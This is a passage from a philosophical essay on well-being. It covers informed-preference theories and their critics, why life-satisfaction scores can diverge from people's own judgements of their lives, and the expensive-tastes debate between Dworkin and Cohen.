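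The essayist Gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's argument depends on the adviser never making a mistake. Nobody demands this of other judgements, and an adviser who compared lives two at a time with imperfect memory could still be right about most pairs. This is a good reply if the adviser's verdict is evidence of what is good for a person. It is less useful to a theorist who defines the person's good as whatever the adviser recommends, because then the adviser has nothing independent to be wrong about. That theorist would do better to accept that some pairs of lives have no ranking.

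### Whose advice is it?

Rosati's other argument is that, even if the adviser could exist, a person may have no reason to care what her fully informed self wants for her. Rosati reasons that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she is able to care about, and that becoming fully informed may change her character and concerns. In Norlin's example, a woman hurts her friends by pointing out their faults, and her adviser needs empathy to understand how much. If the woman has no empathy, she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than a hater of chocolate would care that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order the chocolate pie. Mark Johnston had earlier raised the same complaint by imagining someone who answers "So what?" on hearing the ideal observer's verdict.

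Railton's formula may not avoid this, even though the adviser is thinking about the actual person's situation. Shemmer asks what standard she applies when she does so. A man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, though this would benefit only the man. Marta⁺ could want things for Marta in the same way. If we stipulate that Marta⁺ is benevolent, we are saying that she wants what is good for Marta, but what is good for Marta is what the formula was supposed to define.

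Some philosophers reject Rosati's premises. Sarch (2010) denies that a thing can be good for someone only if she can care about it, and argues that all five of Rosati's arguments for this claim fail. This reply weakens the appeal of preference theories, since many people accept them because they think a person's good should not be alien to her. Beaulieu (1997) gives up less by counting personal ideals among the things that already motivate someone. A cynic who wishes he were kinder then has a reason to listen to a kinder version of himself, though Rosati's objection still applies to a cynic with no such wish.

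In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) shows how reasonable corrections to people's desires lead to this unreachable adviser. Cathy does not want a cat because she wrongly believes that she is allergic. Dave is lonely but has never considered that a cat would be good company. A third person would love opera after hearing some, and a fourth would love performing if he were less shy. It seems right to correct each of these people. But such corrections eventually require the adviser to consider every option from the perspective of every personality the person might develop, and we cannot say which personality is the right one without already knowing what makes a life go well.

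Noggle would tie well-being to the concerns central to a person's identity. On this kind of view, a correction counts when it serves something the person already cares about. Dave wants company, so he makes a mistake by his own standards when he overlooks the cat. It is much less clear that a contented accountant makes such a mistake by not becoming someone who would enjoy stand-up comedy.

### The same facts, presented differently

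Brandt wanted people to picture the facts in an ideally vivid way. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, that these produce different desires, and that none of them is the ideal one. Marta could read a table of illness rates among night workers or spend an evening with a retired packer who still cannot sleep. She might learn much the same thing either way, but the evening would probably affect her more. Asking for the most vivid presentation does not settle the matter, because she could also picture the smaller pay packet vividly.

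The best response is to present the facts in several ways and rely only on the rankings that stay the same across them. Fumagalli similarly notes that when people's willingness to pay for something varies with how one asks, an economist can still set a lower and an upper bound. Suppose Marta would give up 12% of her pay for the day shift when she looks at the table and 20% after the evening with the retired packer. A 10% cut is clearly worth it to her and a 25% cut is not, while her informed preferences leave a 15% cut undecided. A range is less precise than a single figure, but it answers the question Marta faces.

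### Why correct preferences at all?

David Enoch asks why we should correct a person's desires at all if her desires are what make things good for her. He compares correcting them to replacing the battery in a watch. We replace the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a flat battery would not matter. So a philosopher who corrects people's desires seems to assume that there is already a fact about what is good for them.

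Sobel accepts the challenge, although he had attacked the full-information version fifteen years earlier. He compares informing someone's desires to running an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we let her rinse her mouth between flavours and make sure that toothpaste does not spoil the first one. We take these precautions so that she reacts to what the ice cream is really like, and we need no view about which flavour ought to win. In the same way, information lets a person's desires respond to the real options. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, for example, may benefit from eating it even though she does not yet want to.

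Sobel's answer also helps us decide where to stop correcting. Telling Cathy that she has no allergy gives her a truer picture of life with a cat, whereas making a shy man bold changes the person doing the judging, which the tasting gives no reason to do. Acquired tastes are harder to classify, because learning to hear what is going on in an opera both adds information and changes the person.

### The inner rational agent

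Some behavioural economists appear to treat the improved self as a real part of the person. They attribute inconsistent choices to errors, and then try to recover the preferences that people's choices would have revealed without those errors. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argued that this approach assumes each person has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology prevents the agent from acting on them. They saw no general reason to believe such agents exist.

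A diner might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, even though she knows how both taste and how each will affect her waistline. It is hard to find a mistake in her reasoning for either choice, so correcting her mistakes will not tell us which she really prefers.

Fumagalli presents the objection as a dilemma. If informed preferences are actual states of mind, there is little psychological evidence that they form the consistent set economists want. If they are only what a person would prefer under other conditions, it is unclear why they bear on her welfare. Tyler Cowen, for instance, has written that a version of himself with a radically different brain would be a different individual and could not judge his welfare.

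Fumagalli's main reply is that tests of information and consistency apply to preferences, not to the mental process behind them. An economist can check whether Marta has her facts right, and whether her rankings run in a circle, without assuming that she had those rankings all along. He adds that people usually do better when they satisfy informed and consistent preferences. For example, someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a might start with b, pay €1 to exchange it for a, another to exchange a for c, and a third to get b back, losing €3 for nothing. In experiments that Fumagalli cites, people tend to revise such choices once they notice the circle, which suggests that they accept consistency as a standard for themselves.

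The first reply works well for life projects. A person can form a judgement about her life by thinking about it, and that judgement is still her own even if she did not hold it before. Bernheim, whose rule for conflicting choices also requires no inner agent, holds that people often weigh the different aspects of an experience only when they have to choose.

The point about circles achieves less, because consistency rules out a circle but does not determine where to break it. A diner who always took cake would be as consistent as one who always took fruit. Fumagalli concedes that analysts may be unable to reconstruct informed preferences when inconsistency is widespread, but he thinks this is rare. He also points to eye-tracking data on whether people noticed an option, and to factual questions that test whether they understood it. These methods can expose a misunderstanding, but they cannot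 help with a diner who saw and understood everything.

Perhaps there is no answer in her case, and little depends on it. A great deal depends on the answer for retirement saving, and the critics Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo doubt that anyone can work out what rate a person would save at if she made no mistakes. They are probably right about the exact rate. But a recruit's life project may clearly rank an old age with some savings above one with none, even if it doesn't determine whether she should save 5% of her pay or 7%.

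### How far the weaker standard escapes

Norlin points out that Rosati's two arguments apply only to full information. He thinks Rosati might accept the theory if "informed" meant knowing everything the person is capable of knowing, since she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions" in which someone is calm and aware of the available facts. Rosati has since written that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare, so she would probably accept it as a test of a person's judgement but not as a definition of what is good for them. Marta would still be recognisably herself if she were informed in this sense, and it would be odd for her to ask why her own considered view should matter to her.

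Sobel's objection is also much weaker here. Marta does not have to live every possible life to compare two shifts, because she remembers what it was like to sleep at night. The objection is still a problem for choices that would change the person who makes them. Cath's *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* discusses L. A. Paul's argument about having a first child. According to Paul, you cannot know beforehand what being a parent is like, so you cannot know the value of that experience, and it is not rational to decide by comparing it with the value of remaining childless. If she is right, even a moderately informed person cannot make this comparison. But people can rank these lives on other grounds, such as wanting to raise someone or caring more about their work. R can include such judgements, though it will probably be less reliable for them than for judgements about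 shifts.

Velleman's objection does not depend on full information. It may be even stronger against the weaker standard, since someone who knows only a few facts is more easily swayed by how they are presented.

The weaker standard is also vague. Fumagalli allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice, which is sensible for someone deciding how much evidence to ask for, but more awkward if welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Suppose Heathwood's man with the cherry allergy has read everything about cherries and taken every available test, but the tests missed his allergy. His desire for the pie is as well informed as it could be, and the pie is still bad for him. If Fumagalli says that the man's information is inaccurate, he is moving back towards requiring complete information. The case does not undermine the use of R as evidence, because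 good evidence can sometimes mislead. The weaker standard therefore largely escapes the older objections as a way of finding out how well people's lives are going, but less clearly as an account of what well-being is.

### Preferences about other people

Some preferences seem to have nothing to do with the well-being of the person who holds them, however well informed that person is. In Derek Parfit's example, you meet an ill stranger on a train and come to want them to be cured. You never meet again, and the stranger recovers without you ever knowing. If satisfied desires make us better off, the recovery has made your life go better, which few people believe. Philosophers call this the scope problem. Sobel also mentions preferences that stem from team spirit, patriotism or morality.

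A natural solution is to count only desires about one's own life. Mark Overvold proposed a strict version, on which a desire counts only if it logically cannot be satisfied unless the person exists at the time. That excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery. But it includes a woman's desire to do her duty, even when her duty is to give up nearly everything she has, so the theory implies that her sacrifice is good for her.

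Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it for her own sake. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what is desired and how strong it is. Barrett adds the desire's target and writes D(A, x, s, t), meaning that agent A desires x with strength s for the sake of t. He imagines a woman who accuses her father of wanting her to win an award for his sake rather than hers. Whether or not she is right, her father wants the same thing, perhaps just as strongly, so the difference has to lie in the target.

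On this view, the stranger's recovery does not benefit you, because you wanted it for the stranger's sake. The self-sacrificing woman does not benefit either if she does her duty for the sake of others. A mother can still be better off when her child is safe, since parents often want this for their own sake as well as the child's. A hypothetical person might, for no reason, want a stranger to recover for her own sake rather than the stranger's. Barrett treats this case as a different problem, that of worthless desires, along with Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass.

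An obvious objection is that "for her own sake" just means "because it is good for her", which would make the definition circular. Barrett replies that the target of a desire is a psychological fact, and that people can want something for someone's sake without thinking it will make that person better off. A parent might tell a prosperous and villainous son, "I want you to be a good person for your own sake, even if it makes you worse off." This does seem to remove the circularity. But a woman might also want to be virtuous for her own sake while believing that virtue adds nothing to her well-being. Barrett's theory implies that her belief is false, because virtue benefits her to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. He readily accepts this, but others may feel that the problem has reappeared.

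The life project faces a limited version of the scope problem. R ranks a person's own possible lives, and a stranger's recovery is not normally part of any of them. Self-sacrifice is harder to exclude. A man who gives up his career to nurse his father may judge this the better life, meaning the more decent one. Barrett's distinction helps because an interviewer can ask the man which life he wants for his own sake, and which he would choose if his father were well cared for either way. He may find it hard to separate the two, but an economist who had only his choices would have no way to separate them.

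### Who may say that a choice is a mistake?

Everyone in this debate accepts that people sometimes choose against their own informed judgement. The charge of paternalism is that officials will use this fact to replace people's choices with what officials think they should have chosen.

Ideal preferences make it particularly easy for officials to substitute their own values for those of the person concerned. Ben McQuillin and Sugden describe the concepts of complete information and unlimited cognition as "inescapably normative", meaning that nobody can apply them without value judgements of their own. An official can tell a man that he would give up motorcycling if he were perfectly rational, and the man can hardly disprove it, because neither of them can know what he would then prefer. The weaker standard of informed preference is safer because the man can dispute the official's claim. If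 he knows the accident figures, has thought about them and still ranks a life with the motorcycle higher, that is his informed preference.

An official who wants to claim that someone's choice departs from her life project should therefore begin by asking her, preferably when she is calm and no form is due that afternoon. He can test with factual questions whether she understood the options. He can find out whether she would make the same choice again, and whether she has tried to stop herself from making it. A man who has twice handed his car keys to a friend before going to a bar has given good evidence about what he thinks of driving home drunk. The mere fact that a choice looks unwise is much weaker evidence, because the chooser may simply have a different life project. (Where people have formed their judgements under deprivation, their own testimony may be unreliable as well, which is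 a separate problem.)

Shemmer suggests a useful limit on what an adviser may recommend. It must be possible, at least in principle, to justify the advice to the actual person or to someone she has good reason to trust. Otherwise the advice becomes an imposition. He imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The convert thinks the actual person should convert too, but it would be unreasonable for her to do so just because she heard this. The same limit can apply to officials. If the facts allow a reasonable person to choose either of two lives, an official who prefers one has no mistake to correct in someone who chooses the other.

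In Marta's case the evidence is good, because the judgement that days would be better is her own. An official could offer her a month on the day shift with the right to go back, so that she would learn more about days and have less reason to dread the change. If she returned to nights and said she now thought they suited her better, her informed judgement would have changed and the official should accept it. If she returned while still saying that days were better for her, he could fairly conclude that she was choosing the worse life. He would need a further argument to move her against her will, since knowing that an adult is making a mistake does not by itself entitle anyone to stop them.

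## Why satisfaction scores can depart from a person's own judgement

If a person answers honestly, her satisfaction score partly reflects what she thinks makes a life good, but it can leave out important judgements about her own life. Marta rates her life working nights at 8, yet she believes that working days would be better for her, and an official couldn't learn this from her score. Scores depart from people's judgements partly because feelings affect their answers, but mainly because people have to rate their lives against some standard, and standards change.

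### Feelings and judgements

Interviewers for the European Social Survey ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 to 10, and also how happy they are. The two answers correlate strongly, so many economists have concluded that both questions measure a single quantity, utility, but most psychologists disagree. Feelings such as joy, pain and pride come and go all day, whereas a person judges her life only when she stops to do so, for example when an interviewer asks. Decancq and colleagues therefore find the strong correlation worrying, because it suggests that people answer both questions with some unknown mixture of mood and judgement.

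The difference matters because people want more from life than pleasant feelings. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) recount that Sigmund Freud, in pain from illness, refused anything stronger than aspirin because he would rather "think in torment" than lose the ability to think clearly. They also cite a finding that people report being happier shopping for groceries than spending time with their children, though presumably few of those parents would rather be childless. In the notation, feelings belong in ℓ, alongside health and income, and R determines how much they count. A person could rank lives by feelings alone, but most people do not seem to.

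### The frame of reference

Fleurbaey and colleagues explain a satisfaction score in two steps:

σ = σ(ℓ, R, A)

S = S(σ, d)

Here σ is how satisfied Marta really is. It depends on her life, her ordering R and her frame of reference A, which includes her aspirations, her past and the people she compares herself with. S is the number she gives the interviewer, and d is whatever disturbs her answer, such as her mood that day, a good-looking interviewer or a feeling that she ought to sound cheerful. If these disturbances are random, averaging over many people can remove much of d, but it cannot remove A, because nobody can judge whether a life is satisfactory without some standard.

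In the simplest version, people compare what they have achieved with what they aspire to. Suppose Marta's score is

S = 5 + v − a + d,

where v is a number for how highly she ranks the life she leads and a is the level she aspires to. The numbers below are invented, with d set to zero.

| Marta's life | v | a | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights, among friends without steady jobs | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Days, among friends who are better off | 7 | 5 | 7 |

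After moving to day shifts, Marta has the life she prefers, and v goes up by 1. But she now spends her evenings with people who own their homes and go on holiday, so her aspirations go up by 2. Her score drops from 8 to 7, although she would still refuse to go back to nights.

Her score could also have gone up. R requires only that days get a higher v than nights, so v could be 9, which would give a score of 9. Knowing Marta's ranking and exactly how her aspirations had changed would therefore not be enough to predict whether her score would rise or fall. A lower score would also not imply that she liked her old life better.

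Fleurbaey and colleagues suspect that satisfaction scores do not often fall when lives improve. They are more concerned about scores that stay level. People's standards may have risen along with their lives, leaving their scores unchanged, and it would be easy to conclude wrongly that they do not care about the improvement.

If a person's frame of reference stays fixed, they should give a higher score to a life they rank higher. Decancq and colleagues call this the consistency assumption. They accept that a well-designed question should achieve this, but say it is almost impossible to test because people seldom change their lives without also changing what they compare them with. Even if the assumption holds, it justifies only comparisons between lives that one person rates by the same standard, not comparisons between two people or between one person's scores ten years apart.

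### Equal scores, unequal lives

The model shows what goes wrong in the comparison between the average Icelander and the average Sierra Leonean. Let ℓ₁ be the Icelander's life and ℓ₂ the Sierra Leonean's, and suppose that both people have the same ordering R, which puts ℓ₁ first. If the Icelander has high aspirations A₁ and the Sierra Leonean has modest ones A₂, it can happen that

σ(ℓ₁, R, A₁) = σ(ℓ₂, R, A₂), even though ℓ₁ P ℓ₂.

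An official who concludes from the equal scores that the two lives are equally good is contradicting both people. He cannot say that he is deferring to their judgement, since they agree with each other and disagree with him. (A rule for comparing people who share an ordering, the same-preference principle, follows from this.)

Fleurbaey and colleagues apply a similar thought experiment to Easterlin's disputed finding that satisfaction rises little as a country grows richer. If people in the 1960s had been offered twice their real income, mobile phones, the internet, cheap flights and about ten more years of life, they would surely have accepted, even knowing that everyone else would get the same. People in the 2000s would surely resist going back to the living standards and life expectancy of the 1960s, even if satisfaction scores were the same in both periods.

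These answers are guesses, though they are hard to dispute. Attachment to what they have could explain why people today would refuse to go back, but not why people in the 1960s would choose to give up what they had. People may also be wrong about what will make them satisfied. Fleurbaey and colleagues think there is some truth in this, but they point out that someone can correctly predict that her satisfaction will end up where it started and still want the longer and richer life. A third explanation is that other things, such as social relations, have got worse and cancelled out the gains. People should then be indifferent between the two periods once they hear a full description of both, which seems unlikely.

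A defender of satisfaction scores could account for the extra ten years by multiplying each person's average score by years lived. That would not account for the doubled income, which people would also want.

### Getting used to illness

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that people can adapt to a condition and still want to be rid of it. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study of patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. The patients' moods were similar to those of people without one. Researchers asked them how much time they would give up, if they had ten years left, to have normal bowel function for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%. In an older study, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

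One explanation is that patients pretend to be happier than they are. To test this, Loewenstein, Ubel and their collaborators telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half that the call came from the clinic that treated them and half that it came from university researchers interested in life satisfaction in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction on average. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people spent a week carrying handheld computers that beeped at random times and asked about their mood. The two groups' moods differed only slightly, so the patients' good moods were not just misremembered or made up for an interviewer.

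Patients might also use the scale differently. Someone who has been very ill may give 80 out of 100 to a life that a healthy person would rate at 60, because she imagines a worse life at the bottom of the scale. In some surveys, for example, older people understand "perfect health" differently from younger people and so report less of a decline than they otherwise would. To check for this, researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia. If the patients had used the scale this way, they should have rated these circumstances higher too, but they did not. They also ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the other items than healthy people did, which this use of the scale cannot explain.

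Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the adaptation is real. If so, the patients' feelings have recovered, which is a real improvement in ℓ. They would still give up a good part of their lives to be healthy, perhaps because illness limits what they can do. Healthy people judge similarly. After an exercise in which they thought about how they had got over past events, they expected life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg to be better than they had before. But the exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life they would give up, or how much risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions.

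These trade-offs are hypothetical. Much of this evidence also concerns mood, so it counts more against measuring well-being by feelings than against measuring it by satisfaction. Satisfaction data from a long-running survey of British households show a less dramatic pattern. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) used the survey to follow people who became too ill or disabled to work. On a scale from 1 to 7, average life satisfaction was 5.28 for people without a disability, 4.69 for disabled people who could still manage everyday activities such as dressing and climbing stairs, and 4.05 for those unable to manage one or more of them.

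Oswald and Powdthavee compare the same people over time and estimate that people regain about 50% of the satisfaction they initially lose after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. The psychologist Richard Lucas used a different statistical method on the same data and found almost no adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee also point out that the paraplegics in a small 1978 study were less satisfied than the comparison group, although people often cite the study as showing that paraplegics are as happy as anyone else.

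Critics of satisfaction scores sometimes overstate adaptation by saying that people who lose a limb simply get their old scores back. But even partial adaptation causes a problem when the scores are used to set compensation. Oswald and Powdthavee show that if a court wants to restore a victim's original level of well-being, the right payment falls over time as the victim adapts. The court would owe an amputee less because he had learned to live without his leg, though he might want it back as much as ever.

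### Experienced and decision utility

Kahneman distinguishes decision utility, the ranking that economists infer from people's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad life feels as people live it. Many researchers use satisfaction scores to measure experienced utility. Kahneman argues that an economist who counts whatever people choose as best for them can never find that someone has chosen badly. With a separate measure of experience, she could find, for instance, that an addict is worse off than other people even though he gets all the drugs he wants.

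Evidence other than choices is worth collecting, but when a person's choices and experience disagree, the choice is not necessarily the mistake. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) asked people to choose between hypothetical options and to predict which would give them greater well-being. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves less time for sleep. People usually chose the option they thought would give them greater well-being, but with systematic exceptions. Their choices also depended on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status, even after allowing for predicted well-being.

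Bad forecasting cannot explain these exceptions, because Benjamin and colleagues compared each choice with the person's own forecast of how happy it would make them. Someone who takes a job that she expects to make her less happy must want something else from it, unless she lacks the will to turn it down. She might want a sense of purpose, which could easily be part of her life project, or social status, which is harder to classify because people often pursue it against their own better judgement.

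Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2015), in *Do People Seek to Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being?*, surveyed 2,632 Americans online in May 2014 about their actual lives. They randomly gave each person a question about life satisfaction, a ladder running from the worst to the best possible life, or four questions about feelings in the past week. They then asked whether the person could think of changes that would improve the answer, whether any were easy to make, and why the person had not already made them. They reasoned that if a well-being score covered only some of the things people care about, people could easily raise it at the expense of the rest, as a shopper can spend more on food by spending less on clothes. Raising it would be much harder if it covered everything.

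| Measure | Could think of a change | Said a change was easy | Had more important goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 78% | 37% | 10.6% |
| Ladder | 75% | 34% | 11.7% |
| Recent feelings | 65% | 39% | 13.3% |

Fleurbaey and Schwandt conclude that close to 90% of people seek to maximise their scores. They treat this as an upper limit, because someone may fail to think of a change that would raise their score, or may have other goals that happen to lead to the same life. About two thirds of those who could easily make a change said they had wanted to but until recently could not, mostly for lack of money or time and sometimes because they couldn't stick to it. A third of the people with goals more important to them than their score mentioned their families. In a later summary, Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016) report that people trying to maximise their scores had lower scores than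 those who were not, and attribute this partly to a lack of opportunity.

In *Back to Bentham, Should We?*, Akay, Bargain and Jara (2017) used ten years of data on single people in Britain to estimate how much income they would give up for more free time, first from the hours they worked and then from their satisfaction with their income and leisure. The two estimates were very similar on average, but for some groups, including men, Londoners and more educated workers, working hours implied a lower value for leisure than satisfaction answers did. The data do not show whether these people work more than is good for them or have little say over their hours. Akay and colleagues suggest that high aspirations may also be a cause.

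Together these studies suggest that life satisfaction follows most people's own goals fairly well, and better than feelings do. This supports something like the consistency assumption. It does not make one person's 7 equal to another's, because Fleurbaey and Schwandt's respondents each thought about their own score by their own current standard. The Icelander and the Sierra Leonean could both be unable to think of any way to raise their scores and still be leading lives that both of them rank very differently. (Researchers can use satisfaction data to estimate people's orderings without treating the levels as comparable.)

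### Who is playing God?

Defenders of satisfaction scores can accept much of this and still think the scores are the best measure available. They are cheap to collect, they reflect things that nobody can buy, and they do fall when people become disabled. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, criticises life satisfaction as a theory of well-being, but notes that 96% to 99% of people answer questions about it and that dissatisfied workers are more likely to leave their jobs. The British Treasury now uses life satisfaction as its main measure when it appraises policies by their effect on well-being.

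Satisfaction scores can also be defended on principle, because they let people judge their own lives. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that a person's own point of view is authoritative on whether her life is going well for her. Layard's charge of playing God rests on the same idea. Anyone who dismisses contented answers as the product of adaptation is substituting their own view of a good life for that of other people, "even if they will never feel it to be so".

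The charge has little force against an official who relies on the person's own R, and Layard's reference to what people will "feel" also involves an unstated choice to count their feelings rather than their judgements. A colostomy patient may feel no worse than anyone else and still judge that she would be much better off without the colostomy. If an official ignores her judgement because she is in good spirits, he is the one deciding what is good for her.

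Fleurbaey and colleagues do not think every ordering deserves this respect, since people may be misinformed or influenced by questionable customs. But satisfaction scores are a poor remedy, because a person's errors about her life will usually affect her satisfaction too. Sumner says that a person who is satisfied only because she does not know her partner is unfaithful is not doing well, and he requires satisfaction to be informed and autonomous. This requirement is sensible, but it means that he cannot take survey answers at face value either, and it brings his view much closer to informed judgement.

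Kahneman defends measuring feelings differently, partly because he doubts that people have stable preferences about how to live. If they have none, there is no R to respect, and feelings may be the best thing left to measure. Decancq and colleagues find it too radical to say that people have no idea what is valuable in their lives, and the results on trading years of life for health seem to support their view. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* mentions that Kahneman later gave up on happiness.

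### Plant's two objections

Plant argues that life satisfaction theory is really a desire theory. To judge how her life is going overall, a person has to form a view of how she wants it to go and compare that with how it is going. Being satisfied with her life therefore amounts to having her desires about her life as a whole fulfilled.

This account plausibly describes what people do when they answer the question, but it leaves out the frame of reference. Knowing which lives someone prefers does not tell us how good a life must be before she calls it an 8. The philosopher Daniel Haybron similarly objects that satisfaction measures whether a life is good enough, not how good it is. Plant replies that, on this theory, people may set their standard wherever they like. That may be acceptable in a theory of what makes a life good for one person, but it is a serious defect in a measure for comparing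 people, because an official cannot tell whether a low score comes from a bad life or a high standard.

Plant first objects that life satisfaction theory makes well-being depend on whims. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, so you judged that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, so you judge that it could not be going worse. The theory implies that you were right both times, although only your opinion has changed. It also implies that anyone could have a perfect life simply by deciding that it was perfect.

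Requiring the judgement to be sincere does not answer the objection, because someone could sincerely believe that his life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. The requirement would also hold people to beliefs they are trying to lose. Plant describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who wants to stop believing that his actions are wrong but cannot. It seems that he ought to be able to conclude that his life is going well, yet if only his sincere belief counts, it is going badly.

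This is a strong objection to the claim that a person's judgement makes her life good. It is weaker if her judgement is evidence of how good her life is, because a view that changes overnight for no reason is bad evidence, and an interviewer can ask again in a month. Requiring the judgement to be informed and considered would exclude most whims, though not a strange view that someone has thought about and settled on. Plant accepts that satisfaction scores are useful evidence too, and would keep using them while looking for something better.

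His second objection is that the theory leaves out too many creatures. A dog on fire is obviously suffering, but it cannot judge its life as a whole, so life satisfaction theory implies that nothing can be good or bad for it. The same is true of small children. Sumner wants to include every creature that can feel pleasure and pain, but a creature can feel both without being able to judge its life. We could ask what the dog would think if it were able to judge, but that would be the judgement of a more intelligent animal. We could also count pleasure for those who cannot judge, but that abandons the idea that each individual decides what is good for them.

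Babies have neither satisfaction scores nor life projects, so replacing one measure with the other does not help officials assess their well-being. Officials need other evidence for them, and for adults who cannot form a judgement about their lives, such as signs of pain and pleasure or a list of things that nearly everyone needs.

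## Expensive tastes

A government that tried to make everyone equally satisfied would have to spend the most on the people who are hardest to please. In 1973 Kenneth Arrow gave the example of a taste for plovers' eggs and claret made before phylloxera, an insect, devastated Europe's vineyards in the nineteenth century. Rawls later compared a man who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. On equal incomes the second man is less satisfied, so the government would have to give him some of the first man's money. Most people find this absurd. They may doubt that the second man is really worse off, or they may accept that he is but think nobody else has to pay for his wine.

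Philosophers call a person's taste "expensive" if that person needs more resources than others to reach the same level of satisfaction, whatever the price of the things they like. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, imagines one person who buys a good at $5 and another who prefers a good at $10 but gets twice as much benefit from each unit. On equal incomes they are equally well off, so the second person's taste is not expensive. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, points out that someone who feels the cold badly does have an expensive taste, because he needs heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as everyone else.

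### Louis and Jude

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, used expensive tastes to argue against equality of welfare, the view that a society should move resources between people until no further transfer would make them more equal in welfare. By "welfare" he means either enjoyment or success in getting what one wants. He grants that the view is attractive, because resources matter for what they do for people, and a parent writing a will has good reason to leave more to a blind child than to the others. But if the reason is equal welfare, the parent should also leave more to a child who has become a playboy with expensive tastes.

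Dworkin's main example is Louis. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. In a society where everyone has equal welfare, Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret.
2. On the same income as before, he now has less welfare than everyone else.
3. Equality of welfare therefore requires the others to give him money, which lowers their own welfare.
4. They do not owe him this money.
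5. So equality of welfare is not what justice requires.

Dworkin argues that we can't reject Louis's claim just because he chose his taste. On his view, we can call Louis's demand excessive only if we already know his fair share, and we have to define that share without referring to welfare. Dworkin's case of Jude raises a further problem. Jude starts out with such modest wants that he needs very little money to be as well off as other people. Then he reads Hemingway and cultivates a desire to watch bullfights. He now needs more than before, though still less than everyone else has. If people forfeit any claim to more money by cultivating a taste, Jude has to stay poor. Dworkin would instead give everyone an equal share of resources, which gives Louis nothing extra and lets Jude travel to Spain to see the bullfights.

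Cohen answers that we can define fair shares in terms of welfare, as those that give people equal opportunities for it. Louis had the same opportunity as his neighbours and used it in his own way. Jude's case is harder for Cohen, who would pay for the trip to Spain but thinks that Jude could reasonably accept somewhat less than a normal income, since he gets so much welfare from so few resources. Nicholas (1995), in *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, also objects that many of Dworkin's arguments presuppose the theory of equal resources that he wants to defend.

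### Being worse off and having a claim

Step 4 of the argument is about what other people owe Louis, so it does not show that he is as well off as they are. His neighbours can agree that he is worse off and still refuse to buy him claret. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) imagines two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources who gamble for high stakes, leaving one rich and the other poor. The loser is clearly worse off, but the winner does not owe him compensation.

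A person can also have a claim without being dissatisfied. Cohen mentions Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first asking how happy he is.

In 1975 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thought that the man has a weaker claim to help with the monument than to help with getting enough to eat, even if he cares just as much about the monument. The man's choices and his life project may both put the monument above food, and he may be more satisfied building it hungry than eating well without it. All three indicators could then show that money for the monument would do him more good than money for food, though other people may still have a stronger duty to feed him.

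Scanlon also thought that whether a person chose an interest matters less than it seems. In his view, if people can take up an interest or leave it alone, it is peripheral to human life, and others have no urgent duty to support it. Cohen doubts this, because we treat religious claims as urgent even though some people have no interest in religion.

Sen's unhappy millionaire is a less clear-cut case. In the story, quoted by Decancq and colleagues, a man meets an old schoolmate in a chauffeur-driven Rolls-Royce and admires his high standard of living. The millionaire insists that it is very low. He writes poems that he thinks are very good, but nobody likes them, not even his wife, and he is always depressed about it. His friend believes that he is unhappy but says that the millionaire does not know what "standard of living" means.

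Decancq and colleagues think it would be wrong to compensate the millionaire for his low satisfaction. That seems right, but he may still be badly off. His depression is part of his life, so it belongs in ℓ. If he would gladly give up his fortune for a few hundred admiring readers, he also lacks something he ranks very high. If he would not, and merely assumes that a man in his position ought to have readers as well, his life is good by his own ordering, but he judges it by a very high standard. We can't tell from the story which is true, and how well his life is going depends a great deal on the answer.

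### The same ordering with a higher standard

One of Dworkin's examples is close to a satisfaction survey. Jack and Jill have equal resources, good health and reasonably successful careers, and they enjoy their days about equally. Someone asks them to label their lives on a scale from "total failure" to "very great success". Jack thinks that any busy, engaged life is valuable and picks a high label. Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, expects more of a life and picks a low label. Dworkin sees no reason to move money from Jack to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable.

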